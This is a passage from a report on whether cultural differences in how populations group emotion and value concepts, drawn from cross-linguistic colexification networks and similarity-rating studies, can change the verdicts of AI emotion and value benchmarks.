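# Whether cultures group emotion and value concepts differently enough to break AI evaluations

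## What concept structure is and how it could affect an AI evaluation

Concept structure is the pattern of which concepts a population treats as close, distant or the same. Developers now test whether their AI models recognise what a person feels (an emotion evaluation) or which values and moral judgements the models express (a value evaluation). These tests usually need an answer that counts as right, and people from one population often supply it. That answer may be wrong for another population that groups the concepts differently.

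Persian has a word, *ænduh*, that covers both grief and regret. In the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of Dagestan in the Caucasus, the word *dard* covers grief and anxiety. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) gives both examples, drawn from a comparison of 2,474 languages, and suggests that Persian speakers may understand grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety. Suppose a model reads a message from a man whose brother has just died and must choose his feeling from a list that includes "grief", "regret" and "anxiety", with only "grief" marked as correct. To an English speaker, "regret" looks like a plain mistake. A Persian speaker may see "regret" as a near miss or as correct, and "anxiety" as wrong, while a Dargwa speaker might judge the two the other way round.

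Words are only suggestive evidence of the concepts people have. *From Text to Thought*, a 2021 review by Jackson, Watts and colleagues, gives the example of "funny", which English uses for both the humorous and the odd. English speakers can still tell a good joke from a strange noise. But in *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, the psychologist Asifa Majid suggests that a single word may sometimes reflect a single concept. A language with one term for everything from green to blue arguably has one concept, "grue", and Persian may likewise have one concept where English has two. If so, the question of whether the bereaved man feels grief or regret has no good answer in Persian. Majid also warns that words show how people conceptualise emotions, which may differ from how they experience them. For an evaluation, how people conceptualise emotions matters most, since labels and answer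 keys consist of words.

### Level, structure and expression

"Cultural difference" can mean several things, which affect a test in different ways. In *Introduction to the Methodological Issues Associated With Cross-Cultural Research*, Van de Vijver and Matsumoto distinguish studies of level from studies of structure. A study of level examines whether people in two countries are equally depressed, while a study of structure examines whether they conceive of depression in the same way and whether it has the same relation to anxiety in both places.

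Differences in level often reflect only rating habits. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. The format of the scale also matters. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) describes a study in which Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than White Americans did. The tendency disappeared on a ten-point scale, though the respondents' concepts presumably stayed the same.

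A rating habit of this kind can change average ratings without changing structure. Suppose everyone in a second population answers as people in the first would, except that a rating of *x* becomes *a* + *bx*, with *b* positive and the same *a* and *b* for everybody. The average rating changes, but the correlation between any two items, such as how much grief and how much regret an event would cause, stays exactly the same, because a correlation does not depend on where a scale starts or the size of its units. Van de Vijver and Matsumoto make the same point about extreme scoring that affects only the item averages. If answers pile up at the top of a scale, however, the correlations may shift too, and a rating habit will then look like a difference in structure.

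Anger is a clearer example of a concept that groups different things in different cultures. In *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, the psychologist Kristen Lindquist (2026) writes that people in many Western groups connect anger with blocked goals and violated autonomy, and expect an angry person to assert dominance, while people in Japan connect it with a breach of harmony in a relationship and a wish to mend the breach. Two populations could report the same amount of anger and still differ in this way. Value concepts can differ too, as Van de Vijver and Tanzer show with filial piety, the conduct proper to a good son or daughter. A questionnaire built on the Chinese concept would ask about readiness to support one's parents financially in old age, which is only marginal to the Western concept.

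Concept structure is also distinct from what psychologists call "display rules", the learned guidelines about when to show, hide or exaggerate a feeling. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 50 Japanese and American students watched stressful films. The two groups made a similar range of faces, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before. A model that labels these smiles as happiness will be wrong about the link between face and feeling, but this error isn't evidence of a difference in concepts, because the Japanese students' concept of distress did not change when the experimenter came in.

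Two populations differ in concept structure only if they group concepts differently. People in one population may rate grief as milder, or hide it from strangers, and still group it with the same emotions as people in the other. This distinction matters for evaluations because an evaluator can adjust for rating habits within each population, and can account for concealment by telling the model who else was present, but rescaling can't fix an answer key that separates concepts the population groups together.

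Here, a population means a group whose judgements someone has measured. It may not match a language or a country, so phrases such as "the Persian concept" and "the Dargwa concept" can wrongly suggest that all speakers of a language think alike. Jackson and colleagues, in their 2021 review, caution that a cultural group can speak several languages and a language can span many cultures. Oh and colleagues cite research in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, all working in English, disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. Gallant and colleagues object that researchers often use nationality as a substitute for culture and so miss the variation within each country.

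### Where emotion concepts come from

How much structure ought to vary depends partly on what emotions are, and psychologists have long disagreed about that.

One view holds that a few emotions are biologically given. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Paul Ekman (1992) attributes nine shared characteristics to anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, including quick onset and universal antecedent events, though he grants that the evidence for some is incomplete. He argues that these emotions evolved to deal with fundamental tasks of life, such as escaping danger or coping with loss. Each is a family of states that share a theme supplied by evolution and vary with learning, temperament and occasion. He and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with the brows lowered and drawn together. He does not think the boundaries between families are fuzzy.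 If he is right, we should expect every population to have the same few clusters, with cultural variation mostly inside them. But he sees no reason to expect everyday language to represent the families perfectly. *Ænduh* is compatible with his account, since grief and regret could both belong to the sadness family. *Dard* is harder to explain because anxiety seems to belong with fear, but he could attribute that grouping to the vocabulary.

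The opposing view, constructionism, holds that people learn emotion concepts from one another. In Lindquist's account, the brain continually predicts the state of the body and the world, and this process may produce two general qualities of feeling: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Categories such as "anger" or "pride" come later, as people in a culture learn which situations, sensations and actions tend to go together, and give each combination a name. On this view, populations should all separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones and activated feelings from calm ones, but differ in how they divide feelings more finely. Jackson and colleagues also predict that, if people learn emotion concepts socially, neighbouring language groups should have more similar concepts than distant ones, because neighbours borrow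 from each other and often share ancestors.

The two views agree on more than their dispute suggests. Both predict that joy and sadness will be distinct nearly everywhere, and both allow some local variation. They disagree about less sharply different emotions, such as whether sadness and fear are as clearly separated in one population as in another. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025) argues that the two camps are asking different questions, one mainly about bodily responses that promote survival and the other about how people represent those responses as feelings. That seems right for evaluations, because an emotion evaluation that uses words tests how people represent feelings. A universal bodily response to loss would not settle which words a Persian speaker accepts for it.

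Yardımcı (2026) raises a more radical objection to both camps in *The relational ground of emotion*, a review of 57 studies of small-scale African communities. Yardımcı argues that the main theories all assume an emotion belongs to an individual, whereas these communities locate it in a network of relationships. If Yardımcı is right, asking "what does this person feel?" in a test builds in that assumption before anyone chooses a label.

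### The parts of an evaluation that people supply

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Benchmarks are published tests for comparing language models. The paper describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon and serve as the basis for a claim. Here it helps to split the task and metric into the items, the label set, the answer key, the judge and the scoring rule.

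The items are the messages, scenes or questions that the model receives, and someone decides which situations are worth asking about. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of the benchmarks had new items written by hand and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, so one group's choices can carry over into later tests. In 31.2%, language models generated some of the data. People influence that data less directly, through the human text the models learned from.

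The label set is the fixed list of categories from which an annotator or a model must choose. It limits the possible answers, so a Persian speaker who would have said *ænduh* has to pick "grief" or "regret" if the list offers only those. The forced choice can also hide disagreement. Gallant and colleagues note that people appear more accurate at naming facial expressions when researchers supply the labels, and that their interpretations vary more across cultures when they use their own words.

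The answer key lists the responses that count as correct, usually whatever most annotators said or whatever the authors thought obvious. If answers are free text, a person or another language model judges them instead, and needs some idea of what a good answer is. Oh and colleagues give the example of Korean professional emails, which often open with a seasonal greeting or a remark on the weather when the recipient is a superior. A judge used to American office prose might well mark that opening down as padding.

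The scoring rule comes last and turns the marked answers into a number. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives no credit to an answer that differs from the key, and 40.7% relied on it alone. Some used model judges (17.1%) or human ratings (13.0%). Oh and colleagues object that accuracy, the share of answers that match, assumes a single correct answer and so penalises valid variation. Exact matching also ignores how far an answer is from the key. "Regret" and "delight" both score zero for the bereaved man, though no population is likely to consider them equally wrong.

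Readers of a benchmark score often cannot see these choices. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of evaluation benchmarks, calls on evaluators to disclose how they chose topics, which language the material came from, what they counted as correct and who the raters were. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell which population's concepts the answer key reflects.

### The claim under test

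The worry that differences in concept structure undermine AI evaluations rests on three premises:

1. Concept structure varies between populations.
2. Evaluations depend on the parts that vary.
3. The effect is large enough to change a verdict.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. Establishing the first takes more than a few striking words. People within a population also disagree. Oh and colleagues give the example of Americans on gun control, some of whom put individual liberty first and others public safety. The difference between populations has to be distinguishable from this disagreement within them.

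The second premise fails when a test doesn't depend on the contested boundaries. If a model only has to sort messages into pleasant and unpleasant, the difference between *ænduh* and *dard* doesn't matter. But a test can also depend on them in ways nobody has checked for. Oh and colleagues cite an analysis of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. In value learning, developers train a system to infer from human judgements what people want or approve of, so one population's concepts could affect what the system does as well as how it scores.

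The third premise is the easiest to overlook. The MMLU analysis found that accounting for cultural context can change how models rank, which shows that such effects are possible. But that analysis concerns what models know, and not knowing a fact about a country is a different problem from grouping feelings differently.

In the rest of this report, an evaluation "breaks" if switching from one population's concepts to another's changes how the models rank, changes whether a model passes or fails, or means the score no longer measures the ability it is named for. A shift of a few points that has none of these effects does not count as a break.

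In an invented example of the first two outcomes, two models label the emotion in the same 100 messages from bereaved people, and the pass mark is 80. Model A answers "grief" 70 times and "regret" 30 times, and model B answers "grief" 75 times and "anxiety" 25 times. If the answer key accepts only "grief", B beats A by 75 to 70, but both fail. If it also accepts "regret", which *ænduh* might justify, A scores 100 and B still fails. If it accepts "grief" and "anxiety", B scores 100 and A fails. Real models and keys will seldom differ so neatly, and whether a verdict changes depends on how many items are in dispute and how far apart the models' scores were originally.

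The remaining outcome is a loss of what Bean and colleagues call construct validity, the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about its target. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of a school quiz that asks, "What is the capital of Poland?" The question fairly tests whether pupils know that fact, but as a measure of general geographical knowledge it favours children who live near Poland, so the same marks mean different things in Australia and in central Europe. An emotion evaluation could go wrong in the same way, even if every ranking stayed the same, if "recognises grief" turned out to mean "chooses the label that American annotators would choose". Van de Vijver and Tanzer add that bias depends on which groups are compared. A test that is biased between Germans and Japanese may be sound between Germans and Danes, so any claim that an evaluation is broken must specify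 for whom.

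## What shared words reveal about emotion concepts in 2,474 languages

The broadest evidence that concept structure varies between populations comes from the study that supplied *ænduh* and *dard*. Most cross-cultural studies of emotion had compared only two groups, and the few larger ones had drawn mainly on industrial, globalised nations. Jackson and colleagues therefore used word lists, which exist for thousands of languages, some with only a few thousand speakers. Word lists don't record how alike people judge grief and regret to be, so the researchers had to infer this from colexification, the use of one word in a language for two or more concepts.

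### From word lists to networks

A linguist's word list pairs standard concepts, such as "tree" or "fear", with the local word for each. If the same word appears beside two concepts, the language colexifies them. The Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications (CLICS) combines many such lists and finds the repeats automatically. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with "forest", "tree" and "wood". Russian has one word for tree and wood, and so does Yukaghir, a language of Siberia. French *bois* covers forest and wood, while Yaqui, spoken in Mexico, has one word for forest and tree. These shared words can be drawn as a network in which each link between two concepts is weighted by the number of languages that colexify them. In this example, the link between tree and wood has a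 weight of 2, and the other two links have a weight of 1.

Jackson and colleagues did this with 2,474 languages and 2,439 concepts, 24 of which they classed as emotion concepts. They then measured how close the concepts were with a procedure based on random walks, in which an imaginary walker steps from concept to concept along the links and takes the heavier links more often. Two concepts count as close if the walker easily gets from one to the other, even when no language has a single word for both.

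The researchers built one network for all the languages together and one for each of 20 language families. A family is a set of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, which includes English, Russian and Persian. They kept only families whose networks had significant modularity, meaning their links were concentrated inside clusters more than chance would explain. Each network has the same 24 labels, so families can differ only in how the labels are linked.

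An algorithm then divided each network into communities, which are groups of concepts linked more strongly to one another than to the rest. These communities differ between language families in ways that a bilingual dictionary would not show. "Anxiety" is closely related to "fear" in the Tai-Kadai languages, the family of Thai, but closer to "grief" and "regret" in the Austroasiatic languages, the family of Vietnamese. "Anger" is grouped with "envy" in Nakh-Daghestanian, the family of Dargwa, and with "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian, a family spread across the Pacific. The team's popular article in Behavioral Scientist, *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, adds that Indo-European languages associate "love" with "like" and "want", while Austronesian languages associate it with "pity" and "grief".

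Sorting concepts into communities may make these differences look sharper than they are, because each concept can belong to only one community. If ten languages in a family have one word for grief and regret, and nine have one word for grief and anxiety, the algorithm might put grief with regret. Two more word lists could move it to anxiety, even though speakers' concepts would not have changed.

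### A measure of agreement

To compare two families, Jackson and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of concepts. A pair is shared if both families put its two members in the same community. Some pairs will be shared by luck, so the index subtracts the number that chance would produce:

index = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

Suppose family A groups six concepts as {anger, hate, envy} and {fear, grief, regret}, and family B groups them as {anger, hate}, {envy, fear} and {grief, regret}. Of the 15 possible pairs of concepts, A puts six together and B puts three together. They share two pairs, anger with hate and grief with regret. Chance would produce 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 shared pairs, and the maximum in the formula is the average of six and three, which is 4.5. The index is therefore (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.24. It is 1 for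 identical groupings, 0 for groupings that agree only as much as chance predicts, and negative for groupings that agree less than that.

Missing data can lower the index as much as real disagreement does. If linguists have recorded only one shared word in a family C, for anger and hate, the other four concepts each stand alone. Nothing recorded in C conflicts with A's grouping. But A and C share only one pair, with 0.4 expected by chance and a maximum of 3.5, so their index is about 0.19, which is lower than the index for A and B, which do disagree about envy.

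### How far the families differ

Averaged over all 190 pairs of families, the index for emotion concepts was 0.09, only slightly better than chance. Isolated concepts can make the index artificially low, so Jackson and colleagues used permutation tests, which compare the real result with results from randomly shuffled data, to identify the pairs that agreed more than chance would explain. The average for these 57 pairs was 0.22, about the same as for the invented families A and B.

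Jackson and colleagues describe this smaller set as more conservative. It does guard against overstating the variation, but choosing comparisons because they agree was bound to raise the average. So 0.22 looks more like a high estimate of agreement than a correction for missing words. The other 133 comparisons are ambiguous because some of these families may group emotions quite differently, while others may have too few recorded words to tell.

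Colour concepts served as a yardstick, since they too vary between languages and linguists have studied them for decades.

| Average agreement between families | Emotion concepts | Colour concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Comparisons that agree more than chance | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Emotion still varied more when Jackson and colleagues used equal numbers of emotion and colour concepts.

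Language families that were geographically close also tended to have more similar emotion networks, as the team had predicted. The correlation between distance and agreement was modest, at −0.26 across all comparisons and −0.29 in the smaller set, so distance accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation in agreement. The 2019 analysis can't separate similarity due to borrowing from similarity due to inheritance. Majid points out that English borrowed *schadenfreude* from German, whereas English *rue* and German *Reue*, "remorse", both descend from an older Germanic word.

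The larger difficulty for anyone testing an AI system is that the study compares language families rather than populations of users. Persian and English are both Indo-European, so any difference between them over *ænduh* falls within one network and isn't counted in the average of 0.09. A comparison of families therefore can't show whether American labels suit Iranian users. English and Persian speakers may agree far more than the average pair of families does, but they may still differ on exactly the concepts that a test uses.

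### Valence, arousal and the 200 raters

In all the networks, pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom fell into the same community. But some Austronesian languages have one word for "pity" and "love", which may mean that their speakers see pity as more positive, or love as more negative, than English speakers do.

Jackson and colleagues tested six dimensions that might explain the groupings: valence, arousal, dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether a feeling draws people towards something or drives them away. They asked 200 online participants to rate the emotion concepts, along with five neutral concepts such as "ordinary" and "impartial", from 1 to 10 on each dimension. They then used the ratings in a statistical model to predict which community each concept belonged to. To estimate how much each dimension contributed, they removed one at a time and measured how much worse the model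 fitted.

Valence and arousal mattered far more than the other dimensions. Removing valence worsened the team's measure of fit by an average of 323.5 points, and removing arousal worsened it by 208.8. Removing the next most useful dimension, approach or avoidance, worsened it by only 35.8, and removing sociality by 7.4. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal in the other six. The twentieth family, Nuclear Macro-Je, had only one community with more than one emotion, and the model didn't work. Ratings exist for only 20 of the 24 emotion concepts because the study preceded an extension of the data, according to Concepticon's *Concept list Jackson 2019 24*, an entry in a catalogue of the concepts that linguists use in word lists.

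The study used the same ratings for every language family, so it matters a good deal who the raters were. The article reports that 90 were female and 110 male, with an average age of 34, but not their country or language. If they all came from one population, the finding is that one population's sense of what is pleasant or arousing predicts how languages everywhere group emotions. That would still be some evidence of common ground, because outsiders' ratings should be poor predictors of how a family groups emotions if its speakers drew the line between pleasant and unpleasant in a very different place.

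 The ratings in fact predicted the communities well, so people in most of these families probably draw that line in similar places.

The weak results for the other four dimensions are harder to interpret. Every population might group emotions partly by how dominant they make a person feel, but populations might disagree about which emotions do that. One population's ratings would then be poor predictors of how other populations group emotions, and dominance would look unimportant even though everyone relied on it. Arousal could have the same problem to a lesser degree. Majid cites work in which people from Western cultures described happiness as being upbeat and people from Eastern cultures described it as being solemn and reserved, so a single arousal rating for "happy" may not suit both.

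The neutral concepts may also have favoured valence and arousal. Most emotions are more pleasant or unpleasant, and more arousing, than a neutral concept such as "ordinary". The two dimensions would help the model distinguish emotions from neutral concepts even if they did little to separate one community of emotions from another.

These doubts weaken the claim that valence and arousal are the main dimensions everywhere, but not the finding that communities of emotion concepts rarely mix pleasant and unpleasant ones. That finding is of little help to an evaluation that asks a model to choose between "grief", "regret" and "anxiety", since all three are unpleasant.

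### From a shared word to a shared concept

The method assumes that concepts with the same word tend to be alike in speakers' minds, but some share a word only by accident. English *ear* means both a part of the body and a part of a cereal plant because sound changes made two unrelated words identical. German *böse*, which means both "angry" and "evil", seems to reflect a real connection. Tjuka and colleagues explain that the two cases are hard to tell apart in languages whose history is poorly known, so researchers count both and rely on real connections to outnumber accidents.

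That works best across many families, because unrelated languages seldom share the same accident. It works less well within one family. If two words became identical by chance in an ancestral language, dozens of its descendants may have inherited the coincidence, and each adds to the weight of the link. The 20 family networks are therefore more exposed to accidents than the global one.

Ratings of English words partly test whether colexified concepts are alike. If they are, the average rating of a word's neighbours in a colexification network should predict the word's own rating, and it does so fairly well. For valence, arousal and dominance, these estimates correlate with people's actual ratings at roughly 0.5 to 0.75, depending on the network and the set of ratings, while estimates from randomised networks correlate at about zero. "Proud" is an exception. On a scale from 0 to 1, English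 speakers give it a valence of about 0.91, but the estimate from its neighbours, which include "arrogant" and "pretentious", is 0.22. Other languages may preserve a harsher view of pride than English speakers now take.

But this check covers the part of emotion structure that seems to vary least. It shows that words linked across many languages tend to feel similar to English speakers in valence, arousal and dominance. It can't show that Persian speakers think of grief as closer to regret than Dargwa speakers do. Grief, regret and anxiety are all unpleasant, so *ænduh* and *dard* could both pass the check even if we learned nothing from either word about how its speakers distinguish the three.

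Majid's question of whether *ænduh* has two meanings or one broad one raises a further problem, because the networks start from a fixed list of 24 concepts. They can show that a language uses one word for two listed concepts, but they can't represent a concept that isn't on the list. The Baining people of Papua New Guinea, for example, feel *awumbuk* when overnight guests leave. No combination of "grief" and "regret" captures this feeling, which makes them listless and unable to finish ordinary tasks, and which one description calls a three-day "social hangover".

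Even common words rarely match one to one. *EVOKE* (2026), a dataset of Korean and English emotion words, gives the example of Korean *pukkŭrŏpta*, which covers both "shy" and "shameful". It argues for many-to-many translations, in which a word in either language can correspond to several in the other. *Emotion concepts* (2009) objects to any comparison that decides in advance which terms correspond, since the correspondence is what the researcher wants to measure. It proposes giving people stimuli that evoke feelings and comparing the labels they choose. Majid also wants linguists to establish word meanings through both systematic elicitation and translation.

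Despite these problems, Majid doesn't reject the main finding, and thinks the true variation may be greater than the networks show, because they measure only the links between concepts and assume that the concepts are the same everywhere. That seems right about the fixed list of concepts, but faults in the word lists could just as easily create apparent variation as hide real variation.

### Who wrote the word lists

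Much of what outsiders know about small languages comes from word lists that field linguists collected, often through a lingua franca, a language that both linguist and speaker know. If the lingua franca has one word for both grief and regret, the linguist may write down the same local word for each, even if the speaker would have given two words after hearing two different situations described. The list would then show a colexification, one word for two concepts, that comes from the lingua franca rather than the local language.

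Majid adds that field linguists usually work in one part of the world, where colleagues may share a lingua franca and habits of naming and analysis. This could make their lists more similar, and so make neighbouring languages look more alike than they are.

Jackson and colleagues replied to some of these worries. They used the permutation tests to address sparse networks and the comparison with colour to address glossing, the choice of a standard concept to translate each word. They reasoned that if careless glossing had caused the low agreement on emotions, it should have lowered agreement on colours too. In their supplementary material, they argue that other technical and sampling faults are also unlikely to explain the variation.

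The colour comparison is a good answer to the charge that the lists are uniformly unreliable, but a weaker one to Majid, who thinks translation is especially unreliable for emotions. A linguist can point to something red but not to regret, so the same list may have more errors in its emotion words than in its colour words. Those extra errors could account for some unknown part of the gap between 0.09 and 0.35.

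The correlation with geographic distance suggests that the networks contain more than noise, because random errors wouldn't make nearby language families more alike. But regional habits in how linguists describe languages would produce the same correlation. To separate those habits from real differences in meaning, researchers would have to compare lists that linguists from different traditions had made of the same languages, or question speakers directly.

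Gaps in the records affect even simple counts of how many languages have a word for an emotion. Lindquist et al. (2022) report that, according to linguistic ethnographies, only 22% of languages have a word roughly equivalent to "fear" and 13% have one for "surprise". They acknowledge that both figures are probably too low, because dictionaries of small-scale languages are incomplete, and a language whose word for surprise was never recorded is counted as having none.

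### What the newer data could change

CLICS grew from 221 language varieties in 2014 to 1,220 in 2018 and 3,156 in 2020. The 2020 version, CLICS³, was meant to include only varieties with words for at least 250 concepts, but its editors checked the length of each dataset's concept list, not how much of it was filled in for each variety. Tjuka and colleagues found that only 1,674 of the 3,156 varieties had 250 word forms. The emotion study came out shortly before CLICS³ and used a somewhat smaller collection, so this count doesn't apply to it directly, but its lists may well have had similar gaps.

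The 2025 version, CLICS⁴, applies a lower threshold of 180 concepts to each variety separately. It also drops rarely recorded concepts, which reduces the total from 2,906 to 1,730. The remaining data are less patchy, and each concept now has words from an average of 92 language families, up from 61.

A change in how the database records shared words may matter more for emotions. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) explain in *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application* that in earlier networks, a link meant that some language used one word for two concepts, but the lack of a link could mean either that the words were different or that data were missing. CLICS⁴ distinguishes these cases. A researcher could now check whether "grief" has no links in the invented family C because the languages have a separate word for it or because nobody recorded one, and could leave languages with no recorded word out of the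 comparison.

CLICS⁴ also changes how the database treats broad words. When a language uses one word for arm and hand, linguists may list it under a single concept, "arm or hand", and CLICS³ missed the colexification in such cases. CLICS⁴ splits 85 of these entries into their parts, so Vietnamese *xanh* now counts as one word for two concepts, "blue" and "green". This makes the counts more consistent, but it assumes that such a word joins two concepts, which Majid questions. CLICS⁴ also still draws on existing word lists, so any translation errors in them remain.

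These revisions are large enough to affect results. CLICS³ had 4,228 colexifications that appeared in at least three language families. In CLICS⁴, 1,354 of those no longer meet that threshold, and 1,112 new ones do. The comparison covers all kinds of concepts, and some of the losses must come from the shorter concept list, so it doesn't show how much the emotion networks would change. A new analysis would first have to check which of the 24 emotion concepts are still in CLICS⁴.

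No one seems to have published a rerun of the emotion study on CLICS⁴. Researchers have begun to use CLICS⁴ for other purposes, such as learning numerical representations of concepts (*Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes*, 2026). But *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) still compares language models with the 2019 networks. The average of 0.09 therefore comes from data that the database's editors have since overhauled.

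Moral concepts would need their own analysis. CLICS⁴ includes "sin", "guilty", "blame", "betray" and "wrong", and a single word, such as *böse*, can express both an emotion and a moral judgement. But the emotion results can't replace that analysis, because agreement between language families was about four times as high for colour as for emotion, and agreement for moral concepts could fall between the two or outside that range.

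## What similarity ratings and feature ratings show

Psychologists can also ask people directly how similar two feelings are. These ratings agree far more across languages than colexification networks do, although part of the difference comes from how researchers choose the words and participants.

### From ratings to a map

A similarity rating is a person's judgement of how alike two words or concepts are. For *Networks of Emotion Concepts* (2012), Toivonen, Kivelä and colleagues collected such ratings from 20 Finnish speakers for 50 common emotion words. Each participant spent about two hours rating all 1,225 pairs, from 0 for "not similar at all" to 5 for "extremely similar". The average ratings form a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every word and one number for each pair.

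Few people can see a pattern in 1,225 numbers, so researchers often use multidimensional scaling to turn the matrix into a map. They first convert similarities into distances. Toivonen and colleagues used *d* = 1 − *s*/6, where *s* is the average rating, so two words with no similarity are 1 apart and two words with the top rating of 5 are 1/6 apart. A program then searches for the arrangement of points on a plane whose distances best match those in the matrix. Researchers call the remaining mismatch "stress". The program doesn't label the axes, so researchers have to decide what each one stands for by looking at which words lie at each end.

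No map can show some similarity judgements accurately. In the Finnish data, "feeling love" belonged both to a cluster with happiness and having a crush and to a cluster with missing and pining for someone. Suppose people rate love and happiness at 4, love and longing at 4, and happiness and longing at 0. The distances are then 1/3, 1/3 and 1. But two points that are each 1/3 away from a third can be at most 2/3 apart, so a map must place happiness and longing too close together, or love too far from both. Two populations could therefore have similar maps and still disagree about pairs that neither map shows accurately. Toivonen and colleagues recommend also analysing the ratings as a network, in which a word can belong to several clusters.

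Multidimensional scaling fixes only the distances between words, so two populations' maps can have different orientations even when they show the same structure. To compare them, researchers can rotate and flip one map until it fits the other as well as possible, or place everyone's judgements in a single shared map. They can also correlate the two matrices directly across word pairs.

### English, Japanese and Chinese

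In 1997, the social scientists A. Kimball Romney, Carmella Moore and Craig Rusch compared English and Japanese emotion terms on a shared map. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, describes it in *Is an Emotion the Same by Any Other Name?*. The team asked students who spoke only English or only Japanese to judge how similar in meaning 15 common emotion terms were. Each term had a counterpart in the other language, such as "happy" and *ureshii*. The map's first axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant and its second from passive to active, with "bored" towards the passive end and "angry" towards the active end.

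The team plotted each student's judgements separately to distinguish differences between the languages from disagreement among students who speak the same language. Researchers can then divide the variation into what a common model explains, what culture-specific models additionally explain, and the remaining differences between individuals.

Invented numbers show how the division works. Three English speakers and three Japanese speakers have the following positions on the axis from unpleasant to pleasant:

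| | English speakers | Japanese speakers | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy" and its counterpart | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| "Shame" and its counterpart | −4, −3, −2 | −2, −1, 0 | −2 |

The 12 positions average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 62. A common model that puts "happy" at 2 and "shame" at −2 for everyone accounts for 48 of the 62, or 77%. Giving each language its own average for "shame" (−3 and −1) accounts for another 6, or 10%. The remaining 8, or 13%, is disagreement among speakers of the same language. So a common model can explain most of the variation even when speakers of the two languages barely overlap on one of the words.

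Most terms had strikingly similar positions in English and Japanese, but English "shame" was more unpleasant than Japanese *hazukashii*, and "anxious" and "bored" also differed considerably. The researchers thought the gap for "shame" was a real difference in meaning, not an accident of sampling. Still, it may reflect the choice of translation more than Japanese feelings. When researchers later gave American participants "embarrass" in place of "shame", the English word was closer to *hazukashii*. Japanese speakers may well have a concept as unpleasant as "shame" under another word.

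In 1999 Moore, Romney and two colleagues added Chinese speakers and again found that the groups gave the 15 terms broadly similar meanings. They also mapped the participants, placing people with more similar judgements closer together. Japanese and Chinese speakers who also knew English lay between the speakers of their first language and the English speakers. NSF takes this to mean that the bilinguals had learned many, but not all, of the nuances of the English terms. Bilinguals who check a translated answer key may therefore accept labels that people who speak only Japanese would reject.

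NSF also suggests that the agreement might reflect specialised brain regions for commonly shared concepts. The map can't establish that, because people everywhere lose relatives and meet danger, and they could learn similar concepts from those experiences.

### A longer list in English and Korean

Fifteen common terms leave out most of the vocabulary that an emotion evaluation might use. In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips compared 57 emotion concepts using ratings from 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers. Each participant rated a random selection of pairs from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair within each language group, and the rank correlation between the English and Korean averages was 0.72. Squaring that figure gives a shared variance of about 52%.

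Not all of the 48% unshared variance reflects a difference between English and Korean speakers. The 57 concepts form 1,596 pairs, so each pair's average rests on only about 16 English ratings or 14 Korean ones, and chance differences between raters will have lowered the correlation. If each group's averages correlated at 0.9 with those of a fresh sample from the same group, the highest expected correlation between the groups would also be 0.9. The corrected correlation would then be 0.72/0.9, or 0.80, and the unshared variance would be 36%. The 0.9 is hypothetical, but some correction of this kind is necessary. Translation also adds error. The 25 bilingual translators agreed on only 66.5% of their choices on average, and four more bilingual experts settled the final list.

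Rating habits also explain some of the differences on individual pairs. Korean speakers gave moderate similarity ratings to unlikely pairs such as happiness and regret, which English speakers rated as quite different. English speakers gave higher ratings than Korean speakers to obvious pairs such as guilt and shame. A general preference among Korean speakers for the middle of the scale would produce both results, and the earlier work on Japanese and Chinese raters makes such a preference plausible.

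But a habit like that can't easily change which concepts are closest to a given one. "Unhappiness" was strongly linked to many other concepts in both languages, but its closest neighbours in Korean were active feelings such as anger and exasperation, while in English they were despair, hopelessness and devastation. This is a difference in concept structure, or at least in how well the English word matches its Korean translation. English speakers writing an answer key might mark "exasperated" as a poor description of an unhappy person, and Korean speakers could reasonably disagree.

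### Ratings of 620 concepts in 17 cultures

Pairwise ratings become impractical for long lists, since a list of 620 concepts has 191,890 pairs. The alternative is to have people rate each concept on a few scales and calculate from those ratings how far apart the concepts are.

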